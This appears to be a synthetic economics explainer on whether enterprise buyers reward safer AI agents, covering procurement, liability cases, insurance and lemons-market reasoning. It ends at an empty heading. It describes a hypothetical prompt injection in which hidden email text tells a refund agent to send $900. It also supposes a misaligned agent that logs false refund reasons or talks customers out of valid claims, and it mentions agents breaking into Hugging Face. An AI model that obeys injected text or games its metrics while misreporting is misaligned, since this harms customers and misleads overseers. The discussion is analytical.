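# Does the enterprise software market reward or punish safety in AI agents?

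## What companies buy when they buy an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as sending messages or changing records, with limited human direction. An agent can send a reply that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send. By September 2026 more than half of businesses paid for some AI product or service, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), and nearly every large seller of business software now offers agents alongside its older products. Many companies therefore buy agents from the vendors that already supply their email, cloud computing and security tools. An agent with access to those systems can also do damage in them, and some agents are safer to run than others. Whether a vendor benefits from selling a safer agent depends on what companies buy, from whom, and who inside the company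 decides.

An online retailer might use an agent that reads customer email and can issue refunds. The agent starts work when a message arrives. The software around the model, called scaffolding, gives the model the email, the retailer's refund policy and a list of tools, which are actions the model can request: look up an order, issue a refund, send a reply or pass the case to a person. The model first requests the order record. The scaffolding checks that the agent has permission, fetches the record and returns it to the model, which then requests a $42 refund to the customer's card. The agent can then send a reply and close the case without an employee having seen any of it.

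*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To count as an agent, a system had to work with little oversight, pursue a goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things in its surroundings, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. A program that could only process refunds would not qualify because its range of tasks is too narrow, but the general platforms on which a retailer would build it do. Thirteen of the 30 were enterprise agents, which automate work inside a company's business software. Six products, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise, could start in response to an event such as a new email and finish the task with no human involved.

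The sales figures don't clearly show how much of this unsupervised work goes on. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, counted 7.2 billion tasks in a single quarter (EconoTimes, *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3*, 2026), but that number combines agents with simpler AI features. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that business use of AI drops sharply at weekends, just as ordinary company card spending does. Agents working around the clock would flatten that pattern. This evidence is indirect, since an agent that waits for suppliers' invoices would also be less active on a Saturday, but it is evidence against the idea that most business use of AI already runs without people.

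### The layers of supply

Several companies help provide the retailer's agent. One important kind is the suite vendor, which sells a set of business software products together under one licence.

| Layer | Contribution to the refund agent | Main names in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model that interprets the email and picks the next action | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Agent platform | Scaffolding, tools, permissions and logs | Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, ServiceNow, Google Gemini Enterprise, OpenAI AgentKit; younger firms such as Decagon |
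| Suite vendor | The mailbox and business records, and often the licence that includes the agent | Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, SAP |
| Deployer | The refund policy, the limits on the agent and the staff who watch it | The retailer itself |

Few firms compete to supply the models that agents run on. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic held 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Although few firms compete, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* found that a developer typically has one of the best models for the price for only a few months.

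The platform layer is crowded. The Information counted 16 established companies selling agents and remarked on how alike the products were. Nearly all the companies promised that their agents could handle everything from customer emails to IT requests.

These layers overlap. Google sells at all three vendor layers. Anthropic, which began as a model developer, now sells tools for legal and financial work directly to businesses. Salesforce launched a per-user version of its Agentforce Coworker in November 2026 and connected it to other vendors' office suites, according to Frontier's *Salesforce Expands Agentforce Coworker* (2026). In the other direction, *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) describes Microsoft's Copilot working beside an Outlook email thread and changing a Salesforce record. Salesforce's rules determine which changes the user may make, while Microsoft governs the surrounding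 emails and conversations. If the record comes out wrong, the customer needs evidence from both companies to find out why.

A buyer may not choose the model. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that 90% of Copilot queries used an automatic mode that sends each task to whichever model offers the best mix of quality, speed and cost. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presents this as protection against dependence on one model developer, and it may well be. It also means that the model behind an agent can change from one day to the next. Staufer and colleagues describe an enterprise agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, in which neither side fully controls or can see what the other contributes.

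### How a company buys an agent

A purchase starts with a sponsor, here the retailer's head of customer service, who wants refunds issued in minutes instead of days. The sponsor draws up a shortlist, perhaps runs a trial on real emails, and then needs the consent of other people, who each judge the purchase by their own standards. EM360Tech lists the usual participants: a chief information officer who may back the project, a chief information security officer who assesses the risk, and the finance, procurement and legal departments.

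Security review holds up more purchases than anything else. In G2's *2026 Buyer Behavior Report*, a survey of 1,038 software buyers by a company that runs software review sites, 39% named it as the biggest delay after they had picked a vendor, as did 50% of those at larger companies. Reviewers want to know what data the agent can read, which actions it can take and under whose identity it acts, and vendors answer with questionnaires and certificates. Sacra's *AI Agents Treated as Software* quotes a security chief at a Fortune 500 company who puts agents through the same security, licensing and legal checks as any other software.

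Lawyers then settle how the vendor may use the retailer's data, what service it promises and how much it will pay if something goes wrong. A retailer that already uses the vendor's suite has usually agreed to most of these terms, so the agent is added to an existing contract, often a three-year one. In G2's survey, 70% of buyers said the pace of AI was pushing them towards shorter contracts, though 84% had moved at least three specialist tools onto all-in-one platforms within the past year. Shorter contracts give a company more chances to leave a vendor, but moving more of its tools onto one platform makes leaving harder.

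An agent's record starts to matter at renewal. Fortune (2026) reported that a tool's internal champions still determine whether it is renewed the first time, and that many users doubt they will renew even products they use daily. The same buyers had almost no tolerance for errors in legal work, compliance and finance, which includes refunds.

The security chief can stop the purchase by refusing to approve the agent's access, the legal department by rejecting the terms, and the chief financial officer by withholding the money. Nearly half of G2's respondents (49%) said their finance chief had reversed a purchase in the past year after the buying team had approved it. Chief executives have the last word on major AI investments at 40% of organisations, according to Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), and they can push purchases through as well as block them.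 Gartner (2026) identified hurried purchases, often urged by a board or chief executive, as the most pressing cause of conflict in buying teams.

The security chief is the person most likely to argue for a safer agent, but seems to be losing influence over the choice. G2 found that information security's involvement in software decisions fell from 32% to 25% in a year, while finance's rose from 31% to 46%. This decline is compatible with the long security reviews if security staff mostly check choices that others have already made.

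Security teams sometimes don't get to check an agent before it is deployed. Reworked cites a survey in which only 14% of agents went live with full approval from security and IT. Gravitee, which ran the survey, sells tools for managing agents and so benefits from a low figure, but it is plausible that departments often adopt agents and security teams find out only once the agents have access. Companies may also skip a safety comparison when an agent comes as part of a suite. Microsoft's E7 licence, which has millions of paid seats, combines Copilot, security products and a console for managing agents. A company that buys it for the security products also gets the agent software, and may never separately discuss whether a rival's agent would be safer.

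### Three meanings of safety

Suppose a fraudster emails the retailer and adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent to send $900 to a particular card. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads to make the agent follow them. It can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. Staufer and colleagues recount that in 2025 security researchers showed that Comet, Perplexity's web-browsing agent, could treat the contents of a malicious page as commands. When security staff call an agent safe, they usually mean that it resists such attacks.

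A head of customer service is more likely to use "safety" to mean that an agent acts reliably within its permissions. Even when nobody attacks it, an agent can misread an order number, pay the same refund twice or apply last year's policy. The total damage depends on how often the agent errs and how much damage its permissions let each error do. A $50 limit per refund caps the loss from each mistaken refund but doesn't reduce the error rate. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, rely on permissions and user roles to limit the damage. They require human approval by default, although customers can let automatically triggered agents run without it.

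Model developers and AI safety researchers often use "safety" to refer instead to how the underlying model behaves. One concern is misuse, as when an employee asks the agent to compile customers' addresses for a stalker and the model complies. Another is misalignment, in which the model pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. For example, a model rewarded in training for satisfying customers might grant refunds outside the policy and log a false reason, because both raise its score. Unlike an unreliable agent, which makes mistakes, a misaligned agent may carry out the wrong task competently and within every limit the retailer has set. Because thousands of companies run the same model, the fault would extend beyond one retailer.

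An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Even with the $50 limit, the fraudster can use prompt injection to extract $49 a hundred times. A model that refuses every improper request from an employee may still confuse two orders. Among real products, Breeze has security certifications and has undergone an outside penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in), but its customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Staufer and colleagues found public information on all eight of their safety topics only for Anthropic's Claude Code, which was also one of eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns. These findings don't rank the agents by safety, because popular products attract more testers and disclosing safety information is not the same as being safe. They do show that a buyer cannot infer resistance to attack from a vendor's thorough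 work on model behaviour.

In a typical purchase, the security review covers attackers and permissions, and a trial on real emails gives some idea of the agent's reliability, but nobody is responsible for testing the model for misalignment.

### What counts as a reward

A market rewards safety if the safer of two otherwise similar agents sells for a higher price, wins more sales, keeps more customers at renewal, or helps its vendor survive when rivals fail. It punishes safety if the safer agent does worse on these measures, perhaps because its checks slow it down or because its vendor must charge more to pay for them. Buyers' stated preferences are weaker evidence than these measurable outcomes. In G2's survey, 87% said they would be more likely to buy from a vendor with transparent AI than from a cheaper, opaque competitor, but respondents didn't have to act on their answers, and the same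 survey showed that security staff were becoming less involved.

The gain from safety also has to exceed the expense. For example, a vendor with 100,000 users that spends an extra $6 million a year on making its agent safer would break even if each user paid $5 more a month. If the price stayed the same and each user brought in a margin of $20 a month, the vendor would have to add 25,000 users, or keep 25,000 who would otherwise have left, to break even.

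For the market to reward safety, four conditions must hold together, and the following sections test them:

1. The buyer bears enough of the harm to care. If someone else absorbs the loss from bad refunds, the retailer has little reason to pay for fewer of them.
2. The buyer can tell safer agents from less safe ones. Otherwise a careless vendor can make the same promises as a careful one.
3. The buyer can act on the difference. A retailer that knows of a safer agent may be unable to connect it to its records, or may have already paid for another in its suite.
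4. The buyer pays the vendor more than the safety costs, through a higher price or through more business.

One missing condition is enough to break the link between safety and profit, and different kinds of safety may lack different conditions. Duplicate refunds appear in the retailer's accounts within weeks, so the first two conditions have a fair chance of being met. A misaligned model could harm people who never bought anything from the retailer, without that harm appearing in its accounts.

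## Who pays when an agent causes harm

A retailer choosing between two refund agents will compare what each would cost the retailer. If the cheaper agent wrongly refuses refunds to people who never complain, the retailer won't count their losses. Economists call such a loss an externality, a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which someone protected against a loss takes less care to prevent it. A retailer whose insurer repays every fraudulent refund for a fixed premium has little reason to look for an agent that resists fraud.

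Both problems limit what a buyer will pay for safety. Suppose a safer agent would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year. If the retailer would bear 30% of that harm, it will pay at most $300,000 a year extra for the safer agent. If the added safety costs the vendor $500,000 a year, the two can't agree on a price, and the agent goes unsold even though the added safety would prevent harm worth twice its cost. In general, safety is worth having when the harm it prevents, H, exceeds its cost, C, but it can be sold only when sH is at least C, where s is the share of the prevented harm that the buyer would have borne. In this example, s would have to be at least 50%.

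That share depends partly on how often victims recover their losses. In the example, other people bear $700,000 of the harm. If they recovered a tenth of it from the retailer, the retailer's stake would rise to $370,000, which is still too little for the sale to make sense. They would have to recover about 29%. A company that fears a rare but ruinous loss may pay more than these averages. One that would go bankrupt before covering the loss may pay less, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

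### Whose loss it is

| Who loses first | Example | How the loss can reach the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | An agent pays the same refund twice or deletes order records | Directly |
| Its customers | An agent refuses a valid refund or leaks an address | Complaints, lawsuits, fines, lost custom |
| Other firms | An attacker uses the agent to break into a supplier's systems | A claim by the supplier, if it can trace the attack |
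| The public | A screening tool turns away qualified job applicants at many employers | Discrimination suits, regulation |

AI agents have already harmed another firm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Those agents belonged to a developer, not a customer, but a purchased agent with wide permissions could in principle do similar damage.

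### What vendors' contracts shift

Business software contracts tend to leave most losses with the customer. Salesforce's standard services agreement caps its liability at what the customer paid for the service in the twelve months before the incident, and excludes lost profits. OpenAI's 2023 business terms had a similar twelve-month limit and did not warrant that the service would be accurate. If the retailer pays $60,000 a year for its agent and a fraudster extracts $400,000 through it, such a cap leaves the retailer with at least $340,000 in losses, even if the vendor was at fault. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap.

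Vendors promise to cover some claims that outsiders bring against their customers, but these promises, called indemnities, mostly concern intellectual property. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over what its Copilot products generate, if they kept the built-in filters on. That promise does not cover a retailer whose agent leaks addresses. OpenAI's 2023 terms also required customers to indemnify it against claims arising from the applications they built on its models.

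A cap affects the first condition by shifting losses from the vendor to the buyer, which gives the buyer more reason to want a safe agent but removes most of the vendor's direct reason to supply one. With unlimited liability, the vendor would save $400,000 by preventing the theft, even if no customer could tell its agent from a careless rival's. With the cap, it would save only $60,000, and any further gain would have to come from customers who notice the difference and pay for it.

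Other companies involved in a transaction can also refuse to cover losses. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). But contracts between vendors and buyers don't bind third parties, and some third parties have begun to sue.

### What courts have decided

The clearest ruling on a customer's loss concerns a chatbot, but its reasoning would fit the refund agent well. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. When Moffatt asked for the money, Air Canada conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading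 words" but denied liability for them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument (Rivers, 2024). It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Business Law Today points out that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company that does produce its terms might fare better.

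The case also shows that a company may pay for little of the harm its agent causes. Moffatt had a screenshot, spent months exchanging emails with the airline and won fifteen months after the flights. If a hundred passengers had each lost C$650 to the same advice and only one had pursued a claim this far, Air Canada would have paid for about 1% of the harm.

A pending case about hiring software may make the vendor liable as well as the company using its product. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a personnel software vendor, and says every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

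US discrimination law covers employers and their "agents", in the older legal sense of someone to whom an employer delegates part of its work. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (July 2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could be such an agent if its customers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

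The judge, Rita Lin, wanted to close a gap in liability. She gave the example of a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who use it. The employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination because they didn't know what the tool was doing, so it appeared that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

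No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Judge Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let Mobley argue that the tools had discriminatory effects. In June 2026 she allowed most of the later amendments to the lawsuit and ruled that California law could apply to applicants elsewhere because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action (*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

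Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer switches on and configures the tools, and that for most of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If Lin accepts these arguments, applicants would probably have to pursue employers in much smaller groups or one at a time.

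Few applicants have sued so far. Experts quoted by Claims Journal suggest that many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI, and that such cases are complicated to bring. Federal agencies might not act in their place. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to stop enforcing the law on the basis of discriminatory effects alone. Mobley's main federal claims are based on such effects.

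### The new European rules on defective software

In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) places some losses directly on the vendor. It applies to products released after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Software counts as a product, including subscription software used over the internet. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without showing that it was careless. "Manufacturer" includes the developer of an AI system and any company that puts its own brand on one. If a defective model makes an agent unsafe, the model's developer can be liable alongside the company that built the agent.

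The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which could be very difficult with a language model. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the directive requires a court to presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely. The vendor may then try to rebut the presumption.

Under the same law, an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the vendor of a defective agent couldn't avoid liability by blaming whoever wrote a prompt injection. The vendor is also liable for defects caused by later updates under its control. Contract terms cannot limit what it owes the injured person, so the twelve-month cap wouldn't protect it against such a claim. The vendor has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the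 time, though member states may remove that defence for certain products. The defence looks weak for prompt injection, which security researchers have demonstrated repeatedly.

But the directive covers a narrow set of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. It excludes pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property. It also doesn't impose liability for privacy breaches or discrimination, although other laws may provide compensation.

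The retailer therefore could not use the directive to recover the $900 that a fraudster had taken, nor could a customer use it to recover a valid refund that the agent had refused. It would not cover losses like Moffatt's and Mobley's either. A customer might have a claim if an online pharmacy's defective agent sent the wrong medicine and it made them ill, or if an agent wiped their family photographs. Office agents mostly put money, business records and confidential information at risk, so the directive will probably change fairly little for the typical enterprise agent. For the harms it does cover, a vendor's incentive to make its agent safer depends less on buyers, because a vendor with a safer agent pays fewer claims whether or not its customers care about safety.

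The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, and that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses one part of the dispute, the harm that agents cause during testing, before anyone has bought them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The new directive would not help victims that are companies, such as Hugging Face.

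### What insurance can and cannot price

An insurer could in principle make safety easier to sell. It sees claims from many customers, can pay for tests that a single retailer could not afford, and can charge less to companies that use safer agents. In the running example, the retailer would bear $300,000 of the harm that the safer agent prevents. If the retailer insures that loss in full and its premium falls by $300,000 when it picks the safer agent, it has as much reason to pay for that agent as before, but the saving is now certain. If the premium is the same for either agent, the safer one saves the retailer nothing under full coverage, or $60,000 if the policy leaves the retailer with 20% of every loss.

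The premiums for these policies don't reflect the other $700,000. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes, so a loss that nobody can hold the retailer responsible for doesn't affect what it pays for insurance.

Some insurers have chosen to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. Like a vendor's liability cap, an exclusion leaves the buyer with the loss, which gives it more reason to be careful. But it does not help the buyer work out which agent to choose, and a blanket exclusion applies to careful and reckless companies alike.

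Others sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This gives Armilla good reason to test carefully, but the policy covers only deterioration, so it would not pay if a tool got 5% of answers wrong when Armilla assessed it and still does. Another start-up, AIUC, ties insurance to its own standard for agents, AIUC-1.

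Test results can affect whether a company gets insurance cover and on what terms. It is much harder to establish whether they also affect the price, and by enough to influence a purchase. Insurers seldom publish their rates for this kind of business. Agents also have a short claims history, so an insurer that wanted to reward a good test result would have little basis for setting the size of the discount.

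### Reputation and regulation

A buyer may stand to lose more than the cost of lawsuits and insurance premiums. A retailer that mistreats customers can lose them without being sued, and the loss may be larger than any damages. Regulators can also impose fines, which under EU data protection law can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. A company that deploys an agent on its customers' data usually carries the main legal responsibility for that data. Banks remain answerable to their supervisors for work they outsource. In the running example, fines and lost business averaging $200,000 a year would raise the retailer's stake from $300,000 to $500,000, just enough for the sale to go ahead.

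This reply works well for heavily regulated buyers and for harms that people notice. It fits Fortune's reporting on intolerance of financial and compliance errors. A bank whose agent leaks account details can expect angry customers and an investigation, so banks have plenty of reason to pay for an agent that won't leak them.

Reputation works less well when victims can't trace what happened to them. A rejected job applicant rarely learns whether software made the decision, let alone whether a different product would have decided otherwise. A misaligned refund agent poses the same problem. The retailer may eventually notice if the agent overpays, because it loses money. But if the agent learns to close cases by persuading people to drop valid claims, the retailer saves money and the agent appears to be performing well in the retailer's records.

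## How hidden quality can drive out safer products

A retailer that pays for every fraudulent refund has good reason to want an agent that resists fraud, but it may not be able to tell which agents do. If it can't, vendors of safer agents can lose money and leave the market, even when buyers would be willing to pay what a safer agent costs.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how this can happen, using the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, later called the article probably the most important contribution to the literature on the economics of information. The argument rests on five premises:

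1. Products differ in quality, and each seller knows the quality of its own.
2. Buyers can't judge a particular product before they buy it, though they know the average quality on sale.
3. All the products therefore sell at one price, which depends on that average.
4. Sellers need a higher price to part with a good product than with a bad one.
5. Sellers of good products have no convincing way to prove that they are good.

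When the price reflects the average quality of the cars for sale, owners of the best cars would get less than their cars are worth, so they keep them. That lowers the average quality and therefore the price, so owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

Akerlof gave an example in which trade stops altogether. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price p of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average quality on sale is p/2. Such a car is worth only three-quarters of p to buyers, so they refuse to pay p. At a price above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No car sells at any price, although every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business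 that never takes place, as well as what cheated buyers lose.

### The argument applied to agents

Suppose a safe refund agent is worth $100,000 a year to the retailer and an unsafe one is worth $40,000. The $60,000 difference is the extra loss the retailer expects to bear with the unsafe agent. A safe agent costs its vendor $80,000 a year to supply, and an unsafe one costs $30,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume vendors can charge whatever buyers think an agent is worth.

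If buyers could see which agents were safe, safe vendors would charge 100 and make a profit of 20, while unsafe vendors would charge 40 and make a profit of 10. Both could stay in business, and safety would be more profitable.

If half the agents are safe but buyers can't tell which, they will offer 70, the average of what a safe agent (100) and an unsafe one (40) are worth to them. A safe vendor would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so it leaves. Buyers then realise that only unsafe agents remain and offer 40. That is a fair price for an unsafe agent, but buyers can no longer get the safe ones they would have preferred to buy for 100.

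Safe vendors stay only if enough of the agents on sale are safe. If a share s of them is safe, buyers offer 100s + 40(1 − s), or 40 + 60s. This offer covers the safe vendor's cost of 80 when s is at least two-thirds.

The threshold depends on how much a safe agent costs to supply and how much damage unsafe agents do. If a safe agent cost 60 to supply instead of 80, safe vendors would stay in the market as long as at least a third of agents were safe. If the cost stayed at 80 but an unsafe agent did enough damage to be worth only 10 to the retailer, the threshold would rise to 78%. More dangerous competitors make it harder for a safe vendor to survive because they reduce what buyers will pay for an agent whose safety they can't judge.

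Even two-thirds is probably optimistic, because software vendors choose how much to spend on safety, whereas a used car is already good or bad when it reaches the market. If three-quarters of agents are safe, buyers offer 85, so a safe vendor earns 5 and an unsafe one earns 55. Any safe vendor could save 50 by cutting its safety work, and the price would barely fall because one vendor has little effect on the average.

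Competition can limit this temptation if buyers have some evidence about quality. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) models sellers who choose their quality and charge a fixed price, and buyers who get a noisy signal of each product's quality. A seller that cuts quality is less likely to have the best-looking product, and this penalty grows with the number of rivals. But if the signals are too noisy, buyers purchase nothing, however many sellers there are. Many companies sell agent platforms, so poor evidence about quality is more likely to be the problem than too little competition.

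*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a lemons market for agents, in which cheap, unaudited products "inevitably" crowd out carefully checked ones. It adds that companies check their agents too little, because a company that checks thoroughly pays the whole cost itself while the precedents, tools and knowledge it creates help everyone else. The second point seems right, but "inevitably" is too strong. Whether unaudited products crowd out safer ones depends on the numbers above and on buyers being unable to observe safety, and some kinds of safety are easier to observe than others.

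### What buyers can observe, and when

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before they buy, such as the fit of a jacket, from those they discover through use, such as the taste of a wine. Economists call these search and experience attributes. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third type, the credence attribute, which buyers cannot judge reliably even after using the product. For example, eating a tomato doesn't reveal whether the farmer grew it organically.

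The safety of a refund agent includes all three:

| What the retailer wants to know | When it can find out | Type of attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Can it cap refunds and require human approval? | Before buying, in a demonstration | Search |
| How often does the agent misread orders or pay twice? | Partly in a trial, then from the accounts within weeks | Experience |
| Does it resist prompt injection? | After an attack, if the retailer notices it | Experience in principle, often credence in practice |
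| Does the model pursue something other than its instructions? | Perhaps never | Credence |

Rare failures make safety hard to judge because a buyer learns little from a good record. Suppose that each year 1% of the retailers using one agent suffer a serious breach, compared with 5% of those using another. Over a three-year contract, 97% of retailers with the safer agent and 86% of those with the riskier one will have no breach. If a retailer initially thought it was equally likely to have bought either agent, three years without a breach would raise its estimate of the chance that it had the safer one from 50% to only 53%.

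Someone with a year of records from a thousand retailers using each agent could tell the two apart, because they would expect about 10 breaches with one agent and 50 with the other. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, see the ability to pool many buyers' experiences as an advantage of independent certifiers. Buyers also often struggle to work out whether the product caused a failure, and certifiers may be better at this.

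Pooling records doesn't help when nobody detects the failure. If an agent talks customers out of valid claims, the combined records of a thousand retailers would make it look excellent. Data theft can also go undetected, since a customer list stays in the database after it is copied.

### Anderson's application to computer security

Business software had this problem long before agents. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson (2001) used Akerlof's argument to explain why bad security products tended to drive out good ones even where vendors competed. His example is a market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each, which buyers can't tell apart. Buyers start by offering $2,000, but only lemons are offered for sale at that price, so the price falls to $1,000. Security professionals often complained of the same downward pressure on price and quality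 in the products they used.

Anderson thought the problem got worse when the people who evaluated a product weren't the people who suffered when it failed. Managers often bought products they knew were second-rate, or even defective, because a well-known supplier made them and nobody would get fired for choosing it. Even with proof that a small vendor's agent was safer, such a manager might still choose one from a well-known supplier, which in the agent market is often the incumbent.

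Official evaluations had a similar weakness. Under the Orange Book scheme, the US government itself tested the products it meant to rely on. Later schemes let vendors choose and pay the evaluator, which gave them a reason to look for a lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under one of these schemes, the Common Criteria, and found none satisfactory. Those cases and the professionals' complaints fit the lemons argument, but Anderson didn't measure prices or show that better vendors had left the market.

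One objection is that security vendors may not know how good their own products are. Anderson and Tyler Moore later accepted this for some products, in a passage quoted in *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). They considered such a market even worse than a lemons market, because buyers have no reason to pay for protection and vendors have little reason to invest in it. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) goes further, arguing that sellers of security generally know as little as buyers, so the lemons model doesn't fit. It cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely.

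The objection probably applies to some kinds of agent safety and not to others. A vendor usually knows more than its customers about its product's resistance to prompt injection, because it knows how much it has spent on testing and which attacks succeeded. It may know little more than they do about whether the underlying model is misaligned, especially if another company developed the model. In that case, vendors have little commercial reason to attempt improvements that they can neither measure nor charge for. This happens before the stage at which safe vendors would leave the market because they knew they were underpaid.

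### Why safe vendors may not prove it

One reply to Akerlof is that sellers of good products should show buyers the evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this idea in 1981. Suppose four agents are worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to buyers, and each vendor can prove its agent's worth at no cost. If all four vendors stay silent, buyers offer the average, 70, for any agent. The best vendor therefore publishes its proof and charges 100. The other three agents are worth 60 on average, so the second-best vendor publishes too. The average of the last two is 50, so the third vendor also publishes. Buyers can then infer that the silent vendor has the worst agent. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI agents, buyers could learn a lot about an agent from its vendor's silence.

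Dranove and Jin reviewed evidence from other markets and found that voluntary disclosure of quality often fails in practice. In 1998, for example, the US restaurant industry's trade association opposed a rule that would make restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. Clean restaurants should have welcomed the rule, or made it unnecessary by already posting their results. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) cites research showing that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to choose cleaner restaurants.

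Unravelling can fail for agents because proving safety costs money. In the running example, a safe vendor earns at most 20 per customer, so it won't pay for outside testing that costs 25 per customer. Large vendors have an advantage because they can spread the cost of one evaluation over many sales.

Vendors may also have no results to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers don't know their own quality, sellers with bad news can hide among them. Suppose one of four vendors has proved its agent safe, another has found its agent unsafe, and two have never run the tests. If buyers think an untested agent is as likely to be safe as not, they value it at 70. They can't tell which of the three silent vendors has the bad results, so they value each one's agent at 60, the average of 40, 70 and 70. The vendor with the bad results therefore gets 60 by staying silent, rather than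 the 40 it would get by publishing them.

Some kinds of safety are also hard to prove. A vendor can show that its agent withstood a particular set of attacks, but not that it would withstand all others. There is also no accepted test that can establish that a model has no hidden aims. If buyers know that no vendor could produce such proof, they can't treat a vendor's silence as a sign that its product is less safe.

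Finally, Erlei and colleagues note that AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmark results while saying little about safety risks or how performance changes in new settings. To judge the product correctly, a buyer has to notice which results are missing. A company that got its agent as part of a suite and never compared it with another is unlikely to notice.

### Renewals, warranties and expert buyers

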